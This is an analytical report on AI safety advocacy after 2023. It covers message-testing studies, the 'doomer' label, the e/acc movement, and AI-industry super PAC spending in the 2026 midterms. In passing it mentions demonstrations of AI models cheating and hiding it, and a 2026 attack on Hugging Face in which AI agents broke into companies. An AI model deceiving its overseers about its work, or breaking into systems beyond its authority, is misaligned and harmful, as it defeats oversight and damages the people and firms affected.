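If votes beat money, campaigners have to attract voters, and warning of extinction may be a poor way to do that. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* calls extinction the field's least mobilising message and proposes opening with concrete harms that are close at hand. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also proposes more concrete messages to mobilise the public. Experiments on messages can test whether a different opening helps.

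Other critics blame the people who gave the warnings. Transformer describes a survey, then about two years old, that asked 17 prominent safety experts what the field was getting wrong. Their main complaints were over-theoretical argument and insularity. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought the field relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals, which look much like power-seeking to an outsider. Daniel Filan of METR said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". On this view, people mistrusted the speakers because of who they were and how they had behaved, and would have mistrusted them in private meetings too.

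John Sherman, a former television producer who came to the subject through Yudkowsky's TIME article, wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to speak in their own communities. Ordinary people may be more persuasive than experts, but they are harder for an organisation to vouch for, as Sherman's own career shows. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording.

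The largest proposal is to seek different allies. Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety will never outweigh the industry's money unless it joins with constituencies that have power of their own. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these symptoms of a disease, which is that a small group of investors and executives is gathering enormous power without restraint, and he thinks people worried about extinction are describing the same disease from another angle. Sherman talks of taking "side roads" to the destination. Transformer responds to fears of dilution by arguing that extinction is already at the bottom of the public's list of concerns, so it may need a coalition to be considered at all.

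Leicht, who objects that other causes would capture such a movement, argued in his 2024 essay that alliances had already hurt safety advocates. In Europe, the advocates mainly wanted rules for general-purpose models, but to save the AI Act at the last minute they sided with a broad group of civil society organisations whose other demands the right and industry disliked. They may be associated with that group for years. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, and opponents could easily say that the union only wanted to slow AI down to protect its members. Leicht grants that the bill's supporters came from across the political spectrum, which makes the Californian case less clear.

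Others doubt the coalition would hold together. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little in common between striking Hollywood writers, towns fighting a data centre and researchers writing about the singularity. A Transformer commenter pointed out that a purely left-wing movement won't influence a right-wing administration, and thought right-wing populists would respond to warnings about both mass unemployment and extinction if these were put in their own terms.

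Leicht is less hostile to popular politics than his essays' titles suggest. In reply to a reader, he said he objects only to building a movement strategically, and that nobody needs to build one where the concern already exists. In *The Flood* (2026), he also complains that the safety movement has staked too much on one political bet because it "lacks genuine breadth". So he and McCoy agree that the movement's base is too narrow but disagree about whether anyone can widen it on purpose.

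This reply concedes more to the early caution than the other replies do, because its supporters accept that the warnings, as people made them, did damage. They deny that the remedy was to be quieter, which contradicts the fourth condition. The reply doesn't refute that condition by itself, though, because a broader public campaign and a quieter private one could both have done better than what happened in 2023. To rule out the private campaign, supporters also need the argument that the better-funded side wins when the public isn't watching.

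### Where the arguments collide

The disagreement over SB 1047 shows how hard it is to hold all of these positions at once. In the comments under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, the safety researcher Buck used the argument from money against the argument for candour. He asked who would have opposed a weaker bill but supported a stronger one, and said it surely wouldn't have been the AI companies and investors who lobbied against the bill and probably persuaded Governor Newsom to veto it. Soares said he had no firm view on whether his version was more likely to pass. He remembered telling the drafters that it would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation. He also thought one could plausibly blame the actual bill for hardening Cruz, Vance, Newsom and Nancy Pelosi against regulation. That concedes what the argument from money denies, that the way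 safety advocates spoke made the opposition worse.

They also disagreed about why officials in Washington had become more receptive. Buck thought it was almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that congressional staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, and that someone has to show them the evidence. He gave much of the credit to demonstrations, such as those of models cheating and hiding it. If Buck is right, the warnings had little effect, so they didn't cause the backlash and deserve little credit for what they seemed to achieve.

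Candour conflicts more directly with coalition-building. Soares thinks that people who fear superintelligence but talk to officials only about bioterrorism are wasting an opportunity, and may exasperate those officials when they return a year later to say that everyone is about to die. He would presumably say the same of people who talked only about jobs. Sherman and McCoy think that talking only about extinction keeps the number of supporters small. Advocates could brief officials bluntly and talk to everyone else about jobs and children, but an aide who can look up an adviser's position on a bill can also look up what the adviser said at a rally.

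In practice the camps have grown closer. Soares and Yudkowsky hosted Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and the next month Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco, the kind of work MIRI's strategy had left to others. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

Some of these arguments are compatible. Someone who believes that companies will fight any costly rule has good reason to seek voters' support, so the argument from money supports the argument for a coalition. But that person can't also claim that a better opening sentence in 2023 would have prevented the fight, only that it would have brought more people to it.

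## Extinction warnings, pause calls and the word "doomer"

Opponents call people who warn about AI "doomers", and Soares partly conceded that the way these people gave their warnings had hardened some of the opposition. If he is right, the damage should show up in how people react when they read the warnings and in how the warners' standing changed after 2023.

### A name older than the debate

In the 2000s a "doomer" was someone who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society, and some of them called themselves that. Around 2018 it became the name of an internet cartoon of a gloomy young man who has given up on the future. People began applying it widely to AI in 2023. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the accelerationists used it freely on social media. Before the Bletchley summit, Politico ran the headline "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's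 AI plans". By 2025 David Sacks was using the word in the White House.

People who warned about AI risk supplied the "doom" in "doomer" themselves. "P(doom)" began as an in-joke among people who worried about AI, and Schumer had picked it up by 2023. The slang came from their years of private conversation, and a careful publicist would have dropped it before going public.

People called doomers have never agreed on how to respond to the label. Some adopted the language of doom, such as Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who expects AI to go badly and named his interview show *Doom Debates*. Others reject "doomer" because it suggests fatalism, while most of them campaign because they think people can still prevent the catastrophe. Yudkowsky and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz began using the half-joking term "AI notkilleveryoneism" because "AI safety" had come to cover everything from offensive chatbot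 replies to extinction. Few people outside their readership picked it up.

Finding a neutral name is hard. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay on that year's disputes, finds problems with several candidates. "Long term" flatters the people it describes and may be inaccurate, since loss of control could do serious harm within a decade. "Safety", if it refers only to extinction, implies that discrimination does not endanger the people who suffer it. "Alignment" can be a euphemism.

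How much harm the label has done is mostly guesswork, because none of the experiments described below tested the word. Its meaning has also broadened, and The Dossier's attack on "AI doomerism" targeted Sanders's forecast of job losses. People would probably have used an insult that covers fear of job losses even if nobody had signed the extinction statement, though it fit the signatories unusually well.

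### Does talk of extinction put people off?

A warning can fail by leaving people unmoved, or it can backfire, so that they end up less worried than before or think less of the whole subject. Advocates of the early caution had reason to fear a backfire, but most of the evidence against extinction framing concerns warnings that left people unmoved.

In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with the extinction statement, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample, in which 31.2% disagreed, and had people give their reasons. Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems mattered more, 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, 21.6% thought AI was not a threat yet and 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction. These figures are rough, because the published percentages imply that only a little over 300 people disagreed.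 They also imply that about 7% of the whole sample gave disbelief in extinction as a reason.

Many of the objectors rejected the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities thought such comparisons might provoke a backlash, but added that someone can object to the ranking and still want action on AI. So the comparison, which was the statement's most memorable feature, may have reduced support for it.

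Agreeing with a survey statement takes little effort, however. When Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, only 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and similar weapons, and 37% for pandemics. People may accept the warning when they hear it but seldom think of it otherwise.

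The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not tone.

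People who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also found a rise on a ten-point scale, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. These effects are small, but they are in the direction the people giving the warnings wanted. If most readers had found the headlines hysterical, the ratings should have fallen.

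Hoes and Gilardi were mainly testing a different complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Their second experiment gave this some support: readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. The effect did not appear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

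The study cannot show whether extinction framing repels people over time. It measured opinions just after people read five headlines, and the published analysis does not cover what readers thought of the people giving the warnings. The headlines were also much milder than an article that raises the possibility of airstrikes on data centres.

Smaller tests found effects in the same direction. Noah Wilson gave 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and relatives, one of four short texts on catastrophic risk. After about three minutes' reading, 79% said they were more concerned. There was no control group, and readers may have guessed which answer he hoped for. A story about gradually losing control raised concern the most and an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally raised it the least, but each text had only 25 readers and the differences were within what chance would produce.

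### Last place in a ranking

The case against extinction messages rests mainly on a different kind of test. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the strongest and weakest of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, produces a ranking and prevents people from rating every message highly.

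Messages about jobs came first, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. They ranked highest among people aged 18 to 24, at fourth out of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so the subject of catastrophe does not seem to explain why existential risk did poorly.

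Trippenbach's team offers three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, and when reminded, they defend their existing beliefs. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unreal. They also engage better with things that touch their own lives than with an unprecedented disaster. The team concludes that a popular movement built around catastrophic risk would be difficult and perhaps counterproductive. It would rather start with jobs, relationships and children, then direct the resulting pressure towards safety testing, audits and liability rules that would also limit catastrophic risks.

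The ranking is credible, but it doesn't support the word "counterproductive". A ranking always puts something last, and a message that ranks below five others may still persuade more people than no message would. Every respondent saw a message, so the survey can't show whether the extinction messages did harm. It also tested only three extinction messages, and a single message can distort the result for a theme. The mental health theme fell sharply because of one badly received line about a chatbot therapist.

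The psychological explanations are weaker still, and the team admits that it has no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a difficult case for its explanation based on the fear of death, because the film did move the public. The team replies that people remembered Hiroshima and the Second World War. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the lack of a precedent the obstacle, so the fear of death explains little. The team's own example of a story that gripped the public is the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

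It also relies on search data. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low, with a peak when the extinction statement came out, while searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025 and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them, though people look up a shocking death for many reasons. Polls on loss of control are less dramatic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites several in which about 60% of people stayed concerned, though other polls suggest that worry about AI's harms in general has declined. The public seems more indifferent to the campaign than repelled by it.

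A British trial comes closer to measuring action. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund from the protest research group Social Change Lab, asks why concern about AI rarely becomes activism. It sets out a plan to randomly assign people to read about different harms, then see whether they would sign a petition or join a group. In March 2026 the Lab ran a preregistered trial of this kind with 3,467 British adults. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

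Two teams, using different methods in two countries, both put extinction at the bottom. They agree less about what belongs at the top. Jobs came first in the American ranking but did only moderately well in the British trial. In the American team's focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain. The index gives the leading harm 100, so it is presumably also a relative measure, and extinction's score of 14 needn't mean that the extinction text put anyone off.

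Turnout at marches is a poor substitute for such tests. On 28 February 2026 the campaign group PauseAI marched through London with two other organisations, Pull the Plug and Mad Youth Organise. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer reports thousands of marchers, while another estimate is about 300. Some campaigners contrast the lower figure with the 1,800 signatures on one Pennsylvania town's petition against a data centre, but signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march.

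### What made the danger believable

In the summer of 2026, researchers testing messages could describe an actual incident, which earlier tests had lacked. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises focus groups held in late July and in August with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen to a script.

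The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had said so. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with the story of that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizeable effect on opinion and says that talk of future dangers no longer sounded like fearmongering.

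The summary omits the number of participants and who paid for the study. The second script also dropped a weak argument that AI makes people stupid and acknowledged that the risks sounded like Hollywood, so the Hugging Face story can't explain the whole result. Still, the result fits a point that *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* draws from another message study, in which the most compelling text was an invented story about a named victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. Extinction may have tested badly partly because the usual messages described no victim or event.

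The 2023 extinction statement made headlines because company heads signed it, but endorsements of that kind did not persuade conservatives three years later. A warning from the head of a competing AI company is also easy to read as a boast. However, people warning about extinction in 2023 had no Hugging Face incident to point to, and waiting for one would have meant waiting until agents were already breaking into companies. Engagious also found that participants supported all six policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those rules might not have needed the extinction argument.

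### The reaction of people with power

None of these tests measured investors, officials or AI researchers, whose hostility did the most damage. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on them, and there is no reason to expect the same result. Voters give up nothing by agreeing that AI should be a global priority, but investors may lose a great deal from a pause, however politely a letter asks for it. Gallup found in October 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if these slowed development, but the people funding the laboratories can still find such rules intolerable.

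Elites were divided over the warnings in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people argue about risk in public, notes that extinction was under discussion in the White House, in Downing Street and at the European Parliament. Within weeks of the extinction statement, the editors of Nature called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and described such narratives as fearmongering. A week later the Washington Post featured critics who compared the worry to a religion. That October Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep learning group, told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were lying about the danger. The warnings won over some heads of government, but the people who made them lost credit with scientists and editors whose approval they had sought for years.

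Yet some of the most damaging coverage was about private influence rather than public warnings. Politico's "doomers" headline concerned influence on a prime minister's plans, and a month later Politico described how a "billionaire-backed network of AI advisers", paid for by Open Philanthropy, had taken over Washington. People who urged early caution about publicity had recommended private persuasion, and reporters made it look like a conspiracy. More public interest in AI certainly gave them a reason to look. But a movement that had avoided open letters and still placed advisers in government would have been at least as exposed to this story, with fewer public statements to show in its defence.

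### Scandals that the warnings did not cause

The FTX scandal predates the pause letter, but it was still in the news after those warning about AI went public. Bankman-Fried's foundation, the FTX Future Fund, had listed AI among its priorities, and its staff resigned when the exchange collapsed. A jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit. Reporters then covering AI safety funding could easily link it to a famous criminal.

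It is hard to say how far this spread beyond insiders. An official or journalist who had heard of effective altruism might reasonably question the judgement of people who had taken Bankman-Fried's money, but most of the public had probably never heard of the link. The warnings made the link more interesting, since few people would have cared which donors paid for an obscure research field. Publicity therefore amplified the scandal, but the scandal would have hurt the quiet approach too, because people who depend on the trust of a few officials have more to lose from a disgraced donor than people who address the public.

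The OpenAI crisis came two weeks after the conviction. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had ties to effective altruism, left the board.

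Many investors concluded that people afraid of AI had nearly destroyed one of the world's most valuable start-ups, but the record doesn't support this well. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that a law firm's review had attributed Sam Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to a dispute over product safety or the pace of development. The company had an interest in that finding, but the board's own statement had not mentioned safety either.

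Wilson complains that the press told the story as a corporate drama and sidelined concerns about AI risk. If so, the episode did little to shape what the public thought about extinction. Among investors it may have done more harm than any letter, because a letter cannot remove a chief executive. Since the directors acted in secret and then declined to explain themselves, an advocate of quiet influence can't easily blame the result on publicity. The episode also can't be the origin of the label, which appeared in a Politico headline two months earlier.

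### The quarrel with AI ethics

The warnings exposed the hostility of AI ethics researchers more than any other drawback of publicity, though the quarrel was already some years old. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* records both sides' grievances but argues that the two camps are caricatures and that many researchers belong to neither.

Ethics researchers complained that safety researchers dismissed their expertise, had much more money and better access to officials, and drew attention to speculative disasters at the expense of people already suffering harm. Some ethics researchers had lost their jobs for raising existing harms at companies that later spent heavily on alignment. They also thought that warnings about all-powerful AI served the companies selling it. Safety researchers answered that their critics ridiculed them instead of making arguments. The insults they listed included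 "fearmongering", "pseudo-religious" and "fixation", and some critics traced the whole field to racism or eugenics. "Doomer" is not on that list, so it probably came from AI enthusiasts rather than ethicists.

The pause letter turned this into a public fight. Within two days, TechCrunch reported that ethicists had criticized the letter for ignoring actual harms. The letter did mention propaganda and job losses, but its critics saw these as token mentions. Scientists who distrusted the industry might have been allies in asking for regulation. Instead, their attacks gave anyone who disliked the letter a respectable reason to ignore it.

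Part of their complaint has turned out to be wrong, at least for individual readers. Hoes and Gilardi found that hearing about extinction did not reliably make people care less about bias or misinformation. Institutions could behave differently, because a funder with a fixed budget or a regulator with twenty staff may well have to choose between these concerns. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that the experiments did not settle this. The finding favoured the warners, but Hoes summarised it on social media as people putting current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, written by one of the warners' sympathisers, accepted the result but called her phrase "beyond obnoxious".

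The warnings therefore amplified an existing quarrel and probably made it worse, though a few more conciliatory sentences in 2023 would not have settled it, because it was about money, status and who had lost a job. Contacts with ethics researchers might have done more and would not have needed publicity, but people at the Future of Humanity Institute had no time for them around 2019.

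## The accelerationist movement and the money behind it

The ethics researchers who attacked the pause letter had little money for politics, but the accelerationists found allies who had a lot and who, since August 2025, have paid for campaigns against politicians who want to regulate AI. If the warnings of 2023 provoked this opposition, it should have formed after them and in response to them.

### A movement older than ChatGPT

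Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter at the end of May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release and ten months before the pause letter. Know Your Meme's entry *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* traces it to posts of 31 May and 1 June in which a few pseudonymous users announced that they had invented a philosophy. One of them, "swarthy", published a founding essay on 31 May.

The public warnings therefore can't have caused the movement, but its founders were already arguing with people worried about AI risk. The founding essay reproduces a post in which the user "bayeslord" insists that "You cannot melt the GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. This looks like a reply to Yudkowsky. In discussions published on LessWrong the year before, he had used an AI that melts every GPU as an example of the drastic step that might prevent catastrophe. Another founder, who posted as "Beff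 Jezos", described e/acc as the response of machine-learning engineers who "have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" trying to control access to AI. The engineers most likely to resent the warnings had thus met them online during the quiet period, even though AI risk was kept out of the newspapers.

In July 2022 Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) gave the movement a theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from a hypothesis in physics that matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture and use up more of it. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as successive products of this tendency. They also see capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to whoever uses them best. They argue that regulators do harm because their models of the economy are crude, their information is incomplete, and their rules suppress the variety that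 lets an economy adapt. Beff writes that e/acc follows the "will of the universe" and has no particular allegiance to biological life. He is not worried that unconscious machines will replace us, because he expects conscious minds to outcompete them.

This is a weak answer to AI risk. A tendency in physics doesn't determine what people should want, and the notes claim that consciousness will win but don't show why. Even if it did, conscious machines could still replace people, which is one of the risks people have warned about. The case against central control is stronger, but it depends little on thermodynamics, and critics of economic planning made it long before AI risk became a concern.

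The movement also had an audience before the pause letter. A post about e/acc by the musician Grimes on 8 March 2023, three weeks before the letter, drew 763,000 views. By the time Forbes identified Beff Jezos that December as the physicist and start-up founder Guillaume Verdon, his account had 67,100 followers, according to Studio Dirt.

Nadia Asparouhova explains this growth in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Many of the people who put "e/acc" in their online profiles did not work on AI. She thinks they were reacting to the hostility that technology companies had faced since about 2016, and to a sense that their industry had become timid. She also names AI safety and effective altruism as the movement's chief adversaries, and says accelerationists found it strange that technologists would ask for limits on their own work, as they did in the pause letter and the extinction statement.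 The 2023 warnings probably helped e/acc recruit, although its founders said they supported alignment research and wanted only the "apocalyptoids" and the power-hungry to lose.

### Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to people with money and political contacts. He co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which, as Mother Jones notes, has invested in dozens of AI companies. He published "Why AI Will Save the World" on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build and own. Unlike an animal, it has no evolved drive to survive, so he thinks anyone who expects it to decide to kill us misunderstands what kind of thing it is. He complains that believers in AI risk offer no testable hypothesis and likens them to an apocalyptic cult. He also accuses some company heads of wanting regulation for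 profit. His greatest fear is that China will dominate AI.

In reply to Andreessen's main argument, safety researchers say that a capable system pursuing almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. This reasoning does not assume that AI will have an animal's instincts, and Andreessen does not address it.

His essay is still the clearest case of a warning giving an opponent something to use. He objects that some believers would accept airstrikes on data centres, which Yudkowsky had proposed in TIME ten weeks earlier, and uses this to present the whole field as dangerous. A milder article would not have given him that argument. But he spends most of the essay on other worries, such as harmful speech, lost jobs, inequality and crime, which people had been raising for years independently of Yudkowsky.

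Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that October, is broader still. He describes a long campaign of demoralisation against technology and lists the names it has used, starting with "existential risk" and including sustainability, social responsibility and tech ethics. He writes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. He names Beff Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints", so by then the most prominent investor in the field was openly borrowing from the online movement.

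AI risk advocates were one of Andreessen's many targets. He objected to sustainability goals and content moderation on the same page, so he would probably have objected to AI rules even without an extinction statement to provoke him.

### From online movement to political fund

In December 2023 Andreessen's partner, Ben Horowitz, announced that the firm would support or oppose candidates solely on their attitude to technology. The following July the two men published "The Little Tech Agenda" ("little tech" is their name for start-ups) and endorsed Donald Trump. They objected to the Biden administration's treatment of AI, but also to its enforcement against cryptocurrency companies, obstruction of mergers and proposed tax on unrealised capital gains.

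Andreessen later said that a meeting with Biden officials in the spring of 2024 had helped him make up his mind. By his account, they told him that a few large companies would develop AI under close government control. Nobody outside the meeting can confirm this. If he is right, he was alarmed by a plan that officials explained in private, not by a public warning.

The online movement's own lobbying effort was much smaller and never had money on the scale that the investors could raise. The Alliance for the Future opened in Washington in early 2024 under Brian Chau, a writer from the same circle, to oppose what it saw as a panic over AI. It campaigned against SB 1047 and blamed the bill on effective altruists. The group was the most direct product of the warnings, since it would have had little purpose without them.

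That money came with Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The previous month, the Senate had rejected the federal moratorium on state AI laws that the industry wanted. Leading the Future supports light regulation and pre-emption, meaning a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It has separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans, and a non-profit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors.

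Stan reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each. The other leading donors are Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) puts the couple's combined gift at $25 million and names Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway among the other investors. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing showed only $50.3 million raised directly. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules.

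A rival network, Public First, appeared some months later to counter it (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Public First wants stronger safeguards and, like its rival, has an arm for each party. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a non-profit connected with the network, on condition that none of the money is spent on elections. Both sides therefore draw on AI wealth, and Anthropic's critics suspect the company of paying for rules that would suit it.

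The industry's fund, Leading the Future, came before any large safety fund, so it was not a reaction to one. Its founders were responding to state legislatures, more than two years after the extinction statement. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim as blocking state rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. Extinction warnings were at most a distant cause of that campaign.

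### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future made its largest single effort against Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores co-authored the state's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to plan for catastrophic harm and report safety incidents. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by 39% to 35%, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026).

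The $8.1 million could have decided a race with a four-point margin, but the result had other likely causes. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million for Lasher, whom the governor and the retiring congressman also backed. Much of the campaign was about Israel, on which the leading candidates largely agreed. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so even if the industry's network kept one author of a safety law out of Congress, it did not gain an ally there.

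Despite its victory, the fund lost support from donors. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Brockman withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million after massive pushback from OpenAI's employees. Conway, the fund's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Bores thought the spending had "served to elevate the issue of AI".

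His case is the best evidence that concern about AI risk drew the industry's money. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, about 30% of it on defeating a man who had written a law against AI catastrophes. If the fund had cared only about the cost of compliance, it could have chosen legislators who wrote more burdensome rules. But it may have picked him to deter other legislators, and a bill that came out of private conversations with a state assemblyman would have made him a target just as much as one that followed a public campaign. The national rulebook the fund wants would also override laws unrelated to extinction, such as Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems.

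### The November midterms

The two networks were less active in the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races there, and campaign finance observers told him that the companies had realised how unpopular AI had become. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future told reporters that money had more effect in primaries, where it could make candidates better known and influence their positions on AI. Both explanations may be true.

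The writer Molly White tracks the political money of the AI and cryptocurrency industries. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) counts $79 million from AI groups across 68 House and Senate seats. The two main networks together claim more, with over $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Their totals probably include spending outside those seats, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future put into the Florida governor's race. The table, based mainly on figures from White and Stan, shows the races where AI money was most conspicuous.

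| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |
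| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Montana House race | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint, Republican. Guardrails Alliance also spent against him | Flint lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary | Marques lost |

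South Carolina was the biggest upset. Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, and Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". Public First helped elect Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047.

These results are a poor measure of voters' views on accelerationism. Democrats did very well overall, and Stan cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans lost regardless of which side of the AI spending fight had backed them. Win rates are also a poor guide. According to NDTV Profit, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future had spent much of its money on candidates in safe seats.

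Some of the winners were not even dependable allies. Byron Donalds, who benefited from the Florida spending, later endorsed state AI rules that the fund's donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, said that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids".

In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The Israeli news site ynet, summarising a Politico investigation in *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), reports that 659 Democratic advertisements mentioned data centres in this cycle, compared with none between 2020 and 2024. It attributes the safety camp's success to turning an abstract fear of extinction into everyday worries about jobs, children and noisy data centres that use a lot of power. It also reports that 56% of voters called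 AI and data centres a decisive or major factor in their choice. Because that question combines the two subjects, some of those voters may have been angry about their electricity bills and had no opinion on superintelligence.

Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that tech titans "build bunkers" while warning that their own AI could end humanity. Politicians can use company heads' warnings against the companies, and accelerationists have no good answer because the warnings come from the people building the technology.

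The industry can still block laws. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate, and a minority needs far less money to stop a bill than its supporters need to pass one. The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million left and intends to spend again in 2028.

### The same method in cryptocurrency

Many of the same people backed a campaign for cryptocurrency in which nobody mentioned extinction, and it is the best test of whether the warnings created this opposition. Andreessen Horowitz was one of the three main donors, with Coinbase and Ripple, to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Cryptocurrency groups spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections. Their largest effort was in Ohio, where they spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry. Fairshake took credit when he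 lost. Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, said that being against crypto was "a good way to end your career".

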